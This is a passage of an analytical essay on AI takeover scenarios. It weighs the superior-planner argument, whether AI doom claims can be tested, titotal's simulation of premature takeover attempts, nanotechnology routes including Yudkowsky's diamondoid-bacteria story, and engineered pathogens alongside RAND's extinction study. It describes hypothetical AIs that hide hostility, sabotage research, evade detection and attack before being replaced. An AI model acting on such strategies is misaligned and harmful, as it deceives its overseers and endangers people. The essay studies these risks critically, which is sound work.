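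Only the break-ins and the false information need hiding, which makes n small. But a critic could fairly say that d is large, since breaking into every leading AI company unnoticed is much riskier than renting a server. One commenter on the story argued that if the AI needs robot factories, armed drones and virus laboratories to do physical harm, people should regulate those, and that the AI's intelligence matters much less. That would deal with the plot as written if people kept control of the dangerous equipment, but in this story they give it away because doing so is profitable.

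### The superior-planner argument

So far the risk at each step has been a fixed number, but defenders of the scenarios object that the AI would plan around whatever produces that risk.

1. A capable planner knows the countermeasures that people have, or can foresee them.
2. It can judge how well they would work against each plan it considers.
3. It makes no attempt until it expects to win.
4. So a list of defences does not show that the AI would lose.

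Premise 1 is easy to accept for published defences. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a note on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make fun of the film villain Ultron and his army of humanoid robots with glowing red eyes. They wrote in December 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o couldn't yet design such an army but was already smart enough to know better. They argue that if readers can see a flaw in a plan, a much smarter AI may well see it too. The premise is weaker for defences that people keep secret or invent on the spot, because the AI would have to guess at them.

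Premise 3 explains why the AI behaves well for so long. The AI can also use this time to strengthen its position, for instance by sabotaging research that might expose it.

The conclusion doesn't imply that the AI would win. That would take a further premise, that a plan which beats the defences exists or will exist later. If there is no such plan, an AI that fits premises 1 to 3 never attacks. A countermeasure can therefore work even if the AI knows all about it, just as a good lock may deter a burglar who sees it. Agent-5 rejects an open coup in *AI 2027* for this sort of reason. A long list of defences may also force the AI to prepare for longer, which gives people more chances to catch it.

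Yudkowsky and Soares support the further premise mostly by comparison with the chess engine Stockfish, whose victory is easier to predict than its moves. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another note on the book's website, adds that a surprising move from a better player suggests that the weaker player has missed something in the position.

The chess comparison shows how someone can predict who will win a contest without predicting the moves. But confidence in chess engines rests on a huge record of games they have won against people. No superintelligence has ever fought a civilisation, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to base their confidence on a theory about what intelligence can do.

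Alexander makes the same argument using the CIA instead of chess. A man asks for one way the CIA could kill him. When he is told that an agent could shoot him in the chest, he says he will wear a bulletproof vest and is now invincible. The conversation then turns to which guns CIA agents carry and how good consumer vests are, although the man's real trouble started when he made an enemy of the CIA. Alexander thinks people who ask how an AI could kill everyone tend to end up in this sort of conversation, proposing a defense against whichever method was mentioned last.

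Alexander is right that a vest defeats only one method. Some countermeasures are much broader, however. Shutting down the computers on which an AI runs would stop all its plans at once, provided that people got to them in time. Alexander's essay does consider one broad measure, self-destruct switches on every robot. He suggests that an AI might get round them by breaking the cryptography that protects the password. He adds that people would have called this unrealistic a week earlier, and that they now say they are sure somebody will have fixed the problem by then.

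### Board games and stronger opponents

Chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only in such even contests. Even then, it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, another chess program. The essay puts AlphaZero's strength at about 3,500 on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, and values a pawn at about 200 points. The best humans reach a little over 2,800. If extra pieces simply added up, a head start of three or four pawns, less than half the value of a queen, would bring a top grandmaster level with AlphaZero.

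Real planners also have to act on bad information. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who was isolated and depended on reports that informants, spies and senior officers had each adjusted to please the person above them. The essay connects this with what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, the many things that get in the way of a plan. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues more mathematically that tiny differences in a chaotic system grow until most forecasts of its future become unreliable, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Extra intelligence can still help, because a planner can predict statistics, such as how often storms occur, without predicting any particular storm.

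*Stuxnet, not Skynet* replies that a superior side can win without a brilliant plan. The conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs used ordinary attacks and sieges and suffered setbacks. They won because a few large advantages in weapons and resistance to disease were enough to upset a delicate political balance. An AI with a similar lead could make mistakes and still win. This is a reasonable answer for an AI that already has the lead. But the conquistadors arrived with steel and gunpowder, whereas a newly trained AI has to acquire everything from the people it means to defeat.

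Friction does the most damage to plans that need precise timing or that begin while the AI is still weak. It does less damage to an AI that waits until it has resources to spare, but waiting risks discovery.

Another objection is that if a stronger planner always foresees the weaker side's defences, strong states should never lose to weak ones. The CIA plotted several times in the early 1960s to kill Fidel Castro, but it failed, and he died in 2016 at the age of 90. Castro had bodyguards, an intelligence service and a state, which protected him much better than a vest would, and the CIA also had to worry about being blamed. Whether the stronger side wins depends on how much stronger it is, what the other side has, and what the stronger side risks by trying.

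*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* objects to inferring catastrophe from the claim that "powerful systems can do unpredictable things". The writer still puts the probability of doom at 2 to 20 per cent, which is "very low" only by that forum's standards. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* compares the superintelligence in these arguments to the hero of *Doctor Who*, who would find a way to win even from a box buried underground.

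*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* accepts the charge and contends that being more intelligent than all humans simply means being able to decide what happens despite their active opposition. On this definition, the argument needs no further steps. The definition has the same weakness as Bostrom's definition of a superpower, because nobody can tell whether a real AI meets it without looking at the contests with humans that it was supposed to settle.

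Alexander makes a weaker claim, which doesn't require believing that the AI always wins. He says that AIs running the whole economy might have abilities that make even a locked box "less than entirely safe", and that people should plan for this.

### Whether the argument makes testable predictions

A theory in which the AI behaves perfectly until it wins looks impossible to check. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask for predictions about the AIs that come before a hostile superintelligence, rather than for the superintelligence itself as proof. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because developers train their models to seem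 friendly. Barnett and colleagues respond that anybody's good behaviour could be discounted in the same way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raised a similar objection in a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026. She said that scientific claims need to be falsifiable so that they don't turn into religious arguments. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepted them in conversation but wanted a chain of physical evidence before anyone used them to write laws. Soares replied in the same report that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and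 make its own nuclear weapons, not one that needs to take people's. Khlaaf and Xing would see the same problem in this reply, because it makes the claim even harder to examine.

How much good behaviour should reassure people depends on how likely a hostile AI would be to slip up. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is secretly hostile, and it then behaves well for a year, their estimate should fall. If a hostile model had an 80 per cent chance of giving itself away in that time, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. If it had only a 1 per cent chance, the estimate should fall only to 9.9 per cent. People can accept cookies without worrying about poison because they know roughly how rare poisoners are and how badly most of them hide it, but they don't know how rare hostile advanced AIs would be or how well they would hide their hostility.

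S.K., replying on LessWrong to the Mechanize essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that both sides should expect to have seen no takeover attempts so far. No existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay added that a logical argument is also evidence. One of them wrote that there are reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers produce it in the laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

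These replies show only that the theory is consistent with the record, not that the record supports it. When *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* raised this point about Bostrom's book, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, conceded part of it. He wrote that the book would have been more impressive with a set of bold short-term predictions that came true, and he could recall only one, that AI progress would not collapse into another "winter". But he argued that evidence could still count against the theory, since evidence can make a claim less likely without refuting it. Another reply in the same discussion compared the theory to aircraft safety engineering, which nobody calls unfalsifiable even though engineers who prevent one fatal defect can always point to another place where one might occur.

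People can check some consequences of the theory of covert preparation before any takeover. A model can behave well for show only if it can tell when someone is watching. S.K. wrote that the leading models are probably aware when researchers test them, and developers' reports on models released in 2026 describe signs of the same thing. This removes one reason for thinking that covert preparation is far off. It also makes a clean test result less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Recognising a test isn't evidence of hostility, since a harmless model could do it just as easily. Comparing how models behave when they believe they are being tested with how they behave when they believe they aren't would give better evidence. If their behaviour stayed the same in both cases as they became more capable, that should count against Yudkowsky and Soares.

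### AIs that act too early

Under Premise 3, an AI that expects to win may still lose. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) builds on this. The title refers to a player in an online game who charged at the monsters while his team was still planning, and got everyone killed. titotal argues that if many AIs are secretly plotting, the first attack will come from whichever one is most overconfident. That attack will probably fail, and it will alert people to the rest.

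titotal illustrates this with a simple simulation. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for a good chance of victory. The right answer is ten, and their estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Each attacks when its own estimate runs out. Although most of the AIs are roughly right, the first attack usually comes after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs it most often comes after 7.5. Because each estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high, the chance that nobody attacks early is (1/2)^m for m AIs. That is about one in a thousand for ten AIs and one in eight for three.

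In another version, developers release new AIs over five years. As the models improve, the preparation they need falls from ten years to one, and they estimate it more accurately. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The AIs won when titotal spread the releases over 50 years and had the earliest models need a century of preparation, because even an overconfident early model then waited so long that a much better one overtook it. When the earliest models needed only 70 years, the first attack again came too soon.

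titotal warns against taking the numbers seriously, and the simulation has the same weak point as the exposure arithmetic, because it treats the AIs' errors as independent. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same estimate, so they count as something closer to one AI than to a thousand. titotal counts successive versions of a model separately, which seems fair if they really do reason differently. An extremely rapid jump in capability would also break the argument, as titotal acknowledges, by taking an AI from harmless to unstoppable before a weaker one had tried anything.

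Some AIs might attempt a takeover early even if they knew they would probably fail. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes a hypothetical model that has just finished training. It knows that its developer will soon replace it and that competitors are training other models, all presumably with different aims. If it does nothing, its aims may have no influence on the future, so even a small chance of success could be worth taking. The same reasoning can lead it to wait if it expects a later misaligned AI to have aims fairly close to its own. It may then prefer to keep quiet so that people go on building AIs until one of them can win.

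*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* proposes that developers could give each generation of a model different aims by making modest changes to its structure and to the random starting point of its training. An AI that knew this couldn't count on its successors to share its aims, and would have to act while it was still weak. The proposal assumes that such small changes would greatly change a model's aims, which nobody has established. It would also be an odd safety measure, since it works by giving a hostile AI a reason to attack.

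Barnett and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the existence of weaker AIs. They reject a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist people and AIs too strong to stop. Microsoft, their example of something in between, would be hard to switch off but couldn't easily take over the world. While AIs are at that stage, they argue, people can observe and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. replies that the company in *AI 2027* also improves its models one version at a time, but doesn't notice that Agent-3 is misaligned until Agent-4 has become hostile.

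Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies would learn much from a failed takeover attempt. *Will there be warning shots?* contrasts these companies with NASA, whose engineers understood every part of the Apollo 1 spacecraft and so could trace its 1967 fire to probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaky coolant line. When an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. That may be good enough if the model was only clumsy, but if it was plotting, retraining might make it less clumsy without stopping the plotting.

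They also expect people to misread the incident. The damage an AI can do doesn't rise in proportion to its capability, so the failures of an AI far short of superintelligence may look trivial. They write that models have already tried to escape or to blackmail people in laboratory tests, and that the public has mostly not reacted, partly because the tests were contrived and the models may only have been playing a role. titotal considered the risk that a weak first attack might falsely reassure people, but thought it would disappear after several attacks of increasing strength. That would require several attacks to happen and the later ones to fail too. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did at least prompt senators of both parties to question OpenAI.

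Both sides cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. They are titotal's example of how strongly people react to a frightening new threat, since 3,000 deaths led to twenty years of taking off shoes at airports. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States also responded by toppling the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if enough people in government already wanted one.

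## Nanotechnology as the means of takeover

An AI that must wait for people to build its factories gives them time to detect it. Molecular nanotechnology would remove the wait by using machines the size of large molecules to build things, putting individual atoms in chosen places. According to *Nanofactory*, a web page by a group of scientists who hoped to build such machines, K. Eric Drexler first made the technical case in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagined the belts, gears and arms of an ordinary factory shrunk to a few millionths of a millimetre. Such a "nanofactory" could make many products, including another nanofactory.

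The idea is frightening because the machines copy themselves. If a machine with the mass of a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, and all its copies each copied themselves once an hour, there would be a tonne of machines after 60 doublings, or two and a half days.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* explains why takeover stories came to depend on nanotechnology. With it, a hostile AI could prepare in secret and kill everyone at once, leaving nobody to retaliate. The AI wouldn't need human workers to keep its computers running afterwards, and it might build better computers too. A writer who gives the AI nanotechnology hardly has to explain why nobody stopped the takeover, so critics have good reason to ask how the AI would get the technology.

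### Yudkowsky's lower bound

In the best-known example, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a primitive nanofactory, which builds better machines, and these build "diamondoid bacteria". The bacteria copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer.

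Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone, meaning that such an AI could do at least this and perhaps something better that no human has thought of. He wasn't forecasting that an AI would use this method, so he wouldn't be wrong if it used another. He would be wrong if the method were impossible, so it matters a good deal to his argument whether anyone, however clever, could go from a beaker of proteins to diamondoid bacteria.

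### titotal's investigation

titotal, who wrote the simulation of overconfident AIs, is a computational physicist and works on simulations of matter at this scale. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal looked into how close scientists had come to building such things. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" turned out to be Yudkowsky's own, apparently from 2021. But a real research programme lay behind it, called diamondoid mechanosynthesis.

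In mechanosynthesis, a tool presses a few atoms onto a chosen spot on a surface and then pulls away, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random. The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who led the Nanofactory Collaboration from the early 2000s, wanted to use mechanosynthesis to build with diamond because it is stiff and strong. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then assemble complicated structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

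A tool this small can't just let go of what it carries. It has to form a chemical bond with its cargo, bond the cargo to the surface, and then break only the first bond. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and ripping it away afterwards. One of the collaboration's papers simulated a tool that carried a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium tip. Pressing the pair onto diamond was easy. Pulling the tool away took more energy, which a machine could supply, but in the simulation the germanium tip failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tip always succeeded, which titotal found hard to believe. Two tools that touched could also fuse together, which would be a problem in a factory meant to run enormous numbers of them side by side.

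Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had started out as a critic, led the only experimental team. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his complaint from a 2005 debate that nobody had done any mechanosynthesis experiments, not even pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. The Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced in a press release that he had won a five-year grant of £1.53 million to attempt such experiments.

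Moriarty told titotal by email that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images. When a microscope's tip loses its shape on silicon, a pulse of voltage or a push into the surface usually restores it. On diamond, the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether a reaction had worked. They moved to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch, which was an achievement but not a step towards a nanofactory.

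titotal concluded that the field was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Scientists had been pushing atoms across surfaces for 33 years, he said, but nobody had used a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

titotal doubted that an AI could develop nanotechnology much faster than people could, mainly because of the experiments. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything this complicated, so researchers use approximations, and good simulations can still take weeks on a cluster of supercomputers. Somebody also has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI working in secret could hire people to do this, but then the work would go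 at their pace. If it wanted to use robots instead, people would first have to build the automated laboratory. titotal thought people would have a very good chance of catching such a project if they looked for it.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Work in the field has since resumed. A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has done much of what Moriarty's team couldn't, and Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, and the researcher often doesn't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) introduced a method that avoids this problem. CBN scatters tall molecules of known structure over one piece of silicon and lowers a flat silicon chip towards them. Each molecule works as a tip and can also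 react with the chip. In 2025 the company used this method to remove hydrogen atoms.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add carbon. They covered the chip with hydrogen, removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a reactive spot, and pressed a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms against it. The pair stayed in the intended place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They drew an X with nine pairs and stacked new pairs on old ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. One pattern of eight atoms needed four transfers, which succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time.

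In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used bare silicon without the prepared spots, and the carbon transferred only 54 per cent of the time. They then changed one atom in the molecule from germanium to carbon, and the resulting tool removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts.

titotal had written that depositing one pair of carbon atoms on a surface "turned out to be too hard". That is no longer true, although the surface is silicon and nobody has yet done it on diamond. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the work another step closer to advanced nanotechnology, but not yet the leap to a molecular assembler.

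Much work remains before anyone could build a nanofactory. Cowie and colleagues worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and they moved to a fresh molecule for each pair of atoms. If the four transfers in their eight-atom pattern fail independently, all four succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per step, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. A nanofactory would therefore need much better accuracy or a way of correcting mistakes. Blue and colleagues have begun to correct mistakes by picking up stray silicon atoms.

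AI has begun to help as well. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had built an AI system to move individual molecules. According to Techno-Science's *This AI builds a material, molecule by molecule*, the system finds carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface, decides where each should go, and learns by trial and error how to push them. It arranged 37 of them in a honeycomb in about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. A person still has to repair the microscope's tip occasionally.

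This automates some of the work that titotal expected to slow an AI down, but each movement takes about a minute. A cube of diamond less than 0.2 micrometres across, much smaller than a typical bacterium, contains about a billion atoms. Placing them at one a minute would take 1,900 years. A faster microscope would help, but making nanomachines in useful numbers requires vast numbers of tools working at once. That was the third stage of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan, and nobody has reached it.

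### Living cells as proof and as a first step

Defenders of nanotechnology can point to living cells as a good precedent. A bacterium is a machine made of molecular parts that copies itself, and algae do it with sunlight, air and water, so physics clearly allows such machines. Scott Alexander, who says he can't follow most of the physicists' arguments about nanotechnology, wrote in December 2026 that he understood this one and thought it a pretty strong existence proof.

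The existence of bacteria shows only that bacteria are possible, though, and people have always lived with them. In ideal conditions, some double every 20 minutes, so one cell could become a tonne in 20 hours, but in practice they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Yudkowsky's machines would need to escape those limits and do things no known cell does, such as spreading to everyone on Earth and then attacking at the same moment.

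Nanomachines are supposed to outperform soft cells because they would be stiff and strongly bonded. Biology shows that molecular machines can work, but not that stiff ones can. Muireall, in a comment on titotal's investigation, explains that stiffness would let a machine place atoms exactly. Without it, molecules drift, each step sometimes fails, and the machine needs a whole system for repair and recycling, as a cell does. Biology is therefore the strongest precedent for machines that resemble life, which would also have the least advantage over it. An engineered pathogen could still do terrible harm, but it wouldn't run the power stations an AI needs.

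Yudkowsky's story instead uses biology as a first step. The proteins in the beaker only have to build a machine that can build the next one. The blogger bhauth disputes this step in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. Yudkowsky had written that he saw little reason why enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, couldn't make diamond. bhauth replies that they can't hold the half-finished product steady. Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others, and adding the fourth requires ingredients so reactive that making them takes extreme conditions in a large container. A commenter who had thought an enzyme might manage it later agreed that it would be very hard but still saw a few routes that might be possible.

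CBN's success doesn't show that the beaker method would work, because CBN's tools place carbon in a vacuum near absolute zero, where no protein could function. titotal also asks why a wobbly biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does.

Yudkowsky replied to titotal's post that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond. (Covalent bonds are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons.) The new term makes the claim easier to defend because it covers many materials besides diamond, but it also makes the claim vaguer. Much of the support for the analysis he called a lower bound comes from calculations about particular stiff materials, so it can't justify the same confidence in a machine whose material nobody has chosen.

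### Possible, and possible soon

Kokotajlo argued under the same post that titotal had missed the point. He thought the question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology in a few years, not how long human scientists would take. The two exchanged rough probabilities, which show where they disagree.

| Claim | titotal | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| A nanofactory of diamond-like material is possible in principle | 0–10% | about 80% |
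| With any material, something self-copying and more impressive than known life is possible | above 95% | about 95% |
| A million cooperating superintelligences could build something like a nanofactory within a few years | probably not | about 50% |

Both admit that these are guesses. They almost agree that some such machine could exist, so the argument from living cells can't resolve much of their dispute. They disagree about how many experiments it would take to find the design and how quickly an AI could do them.

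Yudkowsky has a reason to think that intelligence can replace many experiments. When he first told his story, he recalls in *AGI Ruin*, critics asked how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes into which proteins fold. Then AlphaFold 2, an AI from Google DeepMind, largely did it. That is a fair reply to those critics, and a reason to be cautious about saying which problems AI can't solve. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and nobody has a collection like that for nanomachines. Yudkowsky says that an AI couldn't learn nanotechnology from a million failed attempts, and would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere.

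The people who want to build nanofactories don't think the design is nearly finished either. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's website, the first comprehensive account of an experimental route to a nanofactory appeared only in 2025. Since 2001 the Collaboration has kept a list of technical problems, which it describes as lengthy but almost certainly incomplete. Enthusiasts have been too optimistic before; titotal quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that the technology would arrive no later than 2010.

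Kokotajlo answers that people could carry out an AI's instructions without setting the pace of the work, and that the AI might have a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year or a couple of years. That seems possible if the AI controls an obedient country. But he also says that he wasn't describing a secret project, and that secrecy would probably make the work significantly harder. Without secrecy, nanotechnology is much less useful to the takeover story. If the AI needs a country full of laboratories, people can notice them and may be able to shut them down. If they can't, the AI already has most of the power that nanotechnology was supposed to give it. Kokotajlo also thinks that if the work took ten years or more, the AIs would probably have better ways to take over.

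### Takeover with ordinary robots

An AI without nanotechnology might still be able to take over by other means. Suppose someone puts the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds at 20 per cent, and half of that comes from scenarios with nanotechnology. Once they decide that nanotechnology isn't coming, they should lower their estimate to 10 per cent if the AIs in those scenarios would have had no other way to win, and barely change it if the AIs would have used another method. Critics who refute the nanotechnology scenarios therefore still have to address the other methods, though defenders who switch to one of these have to show that it would work.

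*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an alternative scenario for readers who believe in neither nanobots nor superintelligence. In it, an AI takes control of one country through human politicians who front for it. Robots there build more robots, partly underground, for about a year. Then the AI attacks everyone else with pathogens, nuclear weapons and drones. On this view, the AI needs an industry that runs without people, and although nanotechnology would be the best way to get one, ordinary machines would be enough.

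This version needs no new physics, but it is no longer secret. The essay says the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, that hiding it could be difficult, and that other AIs might use the delay to take over other countries. Its guess of a year also looks very short, since even the robots in *AI 2027*, which don't need to hide, take about two years to spread. The plan becomes much easier if people build the robots and hand them over.

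Alexander now accepts that version. In December 2026 he still listed nanotechnology, starting from biology, as one way an AI might kill everyone. But he wrote that machines able to maintain an industrial civilisation seemed more like technology for the year 10,000 than for 2500, and might be physically impossible. He thinks people who still argue about nanobots are relying on a picture from the 2010s, when the usual scenario had a single AI locked in a box. In his main scenario now, the AI just waits.

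The change of weapon also changes which countermeasures are worth having. A commenter on bhauth's post pointed out that the measures likely to stop a sudden takeover by one AI hardly overlap with those likely to stop people from gradually becoming irrelevant. For example, screening DNA and protein orders might prevent the beaker step in Yudkowsky's story, but it would do nothing about an army that had replaced its soldiers with drones.

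## Engineered pathogens and defences against them

Takeover stories that don't use nanotechnology most often use as their weapon an engineered pathogen, a virus or bacterium altered to make it more harmful. Pathogens already copy themselves and spread without factories, so a writer doesn't have to invent new physics. Clymer's story, the race ending of *AI 2027* and the Sable story all include at least one engineered pathogen. Critics reply that people have fought epidemics for centuries and would fight an engineered one too, with better tools.

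### Killing many people, breaking resistance and killing everyone

A story in which an AI wins by releasing a plague may require the attack to kill very many people, disable organised resistance, or kill everyone. Critics and defenders often conflate these requirements. The Sable plague kills very many people but leaves laboratories, power stations and governments working, whereas Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* sets out to kill everyone.

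A society can lose its ability to organise while most of its people are still alive. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) examine what keeps the United States functioning in a severe epidemic. Food depends on fertiliser, which depends on electricity, which depends on fuel, which depends on transport. They estimate that about 16 million "vital workers", or roughly one American in 21, keep such systems going. For their calculations they treat the loss of half of these workers as the limit, a figure they admit is arbitrary. If only vital workers were affected, the country would reach that limit with more than 97 per cent of its people unharmed. A real pathogen would infect other people too, but vital workers would be among the most exposed because they still have to go to work when everyone else stays at home.

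Killing everyone is far harder, and most of the published analysis concerns that claim.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

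RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Deliberately warming the planet with very powerful greenhouse gases did look like a true extinction threat, though they couldn't say how much an AI would contribute to it. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they couldn't determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, but said they "cannot rule out the possibility". The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to keep acting after the pandemic to reach them.

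RAND's team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail unless it had all four of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. People who cite RAND as showing that AI can't kill everyone therefore overstate the result. The team found one threat that might refute its hypothesis and another that it couldn't dismiss. Only three people looked at only three methods, so failing to find a scenario would also be weak evidence that none exists.

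RAND's pathogen analysis also envisioned humans overseeing and carrying out the attack, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. A takeover scenario has to explain how the AI would get people to do this, or what machines it would use instead.

Vermeer gives an example of how hard it is to kill everyone. If a pathogen killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, one person in 10,000 would survive. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is

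8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000 people.

He says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

This example assumes that everybody catches the disease. If a share *a* of a population *N* catches it and a share *f* of those people die, N × (1 − a × f) people survive. If the disease is just as lethal but a tenth of humanity never catches it, about 820 million people survive, a thousand times as many as when everybody catches it. When a disease kills nearly everyone who gets it, the number of survivors depends almost entirely on how many people avoid it.

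Covid gives mixed evidence about whether people could escape a pathogen through isolation. RAND's *The New Bioweapons* notes that the virus reached Antarctic research stations and isolated Amazonian tribes, and that three in four Americans had caught it by the end of 2022. So remoteness alone is poor protection. But people kept travelling partly because Covid killed only a small share of those it infected, and they would probably take far more care to avoid a disease that killed nearly everyone. Over a billion people in China caught the virus in the six weeks after the government ended its strict controls, which suggests the controls had protected most of them until then.

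### Whether survivors could still resist

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, rejects RAND's test. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, says that conquerors seldom win by killing all their subjects. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and was followed by the country's surrender. It argues that an AI that had gained control in this way could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

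A commenter objected that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only extinction. That is a fair defence of RAND's report, but not of using the report to argue that a takeover would fail. The 820,000 survivors in Vermeer's example would be scattered around the world. If they were spread evenly, a city that once had a million people would have 100 left, with no electricity and no reason to think that an AI was responsible. They might rebuild the species if the AI left them alone, but they could hardly stop it.

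The Rotterdam comparison has its own problems. The Dutch had someone to surrender to, and good reason to expect more bombing if they refused. An AI could accept a surrender only by revealing itself, which would give up the secrecy that protects its computers. Covid has caused more than 7 million confirmed deaths, about 0.09 per cent of the world's population and roughly seven times the Dutch proportion, and no government gave up power to make it stop. The Dutch government also carried on from London after the surrender, and Allied armies drove the Germans out within five years. To keep control, an AI would have to make sure that no such allies remained.

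The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This repeats the superior-planner argument and has the same weakness, because nobody can assess an undescribed method. The Observatory's point about control is better supported, since small forces have often ruled large populations. For a takeover, then, the important question about a pathogen is whether it could stop people from organising. That would take far fewer deaths than extinction, though probably far more than Rotterdam.

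### How much defences would slow an outbreak

A disease's basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. It was roughly 3 for the early form of Covid, and textbooks usually give 12 to 18 for measles, one of the most infectious diseases known. Once people have some protection, the average falls and is called R. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out.

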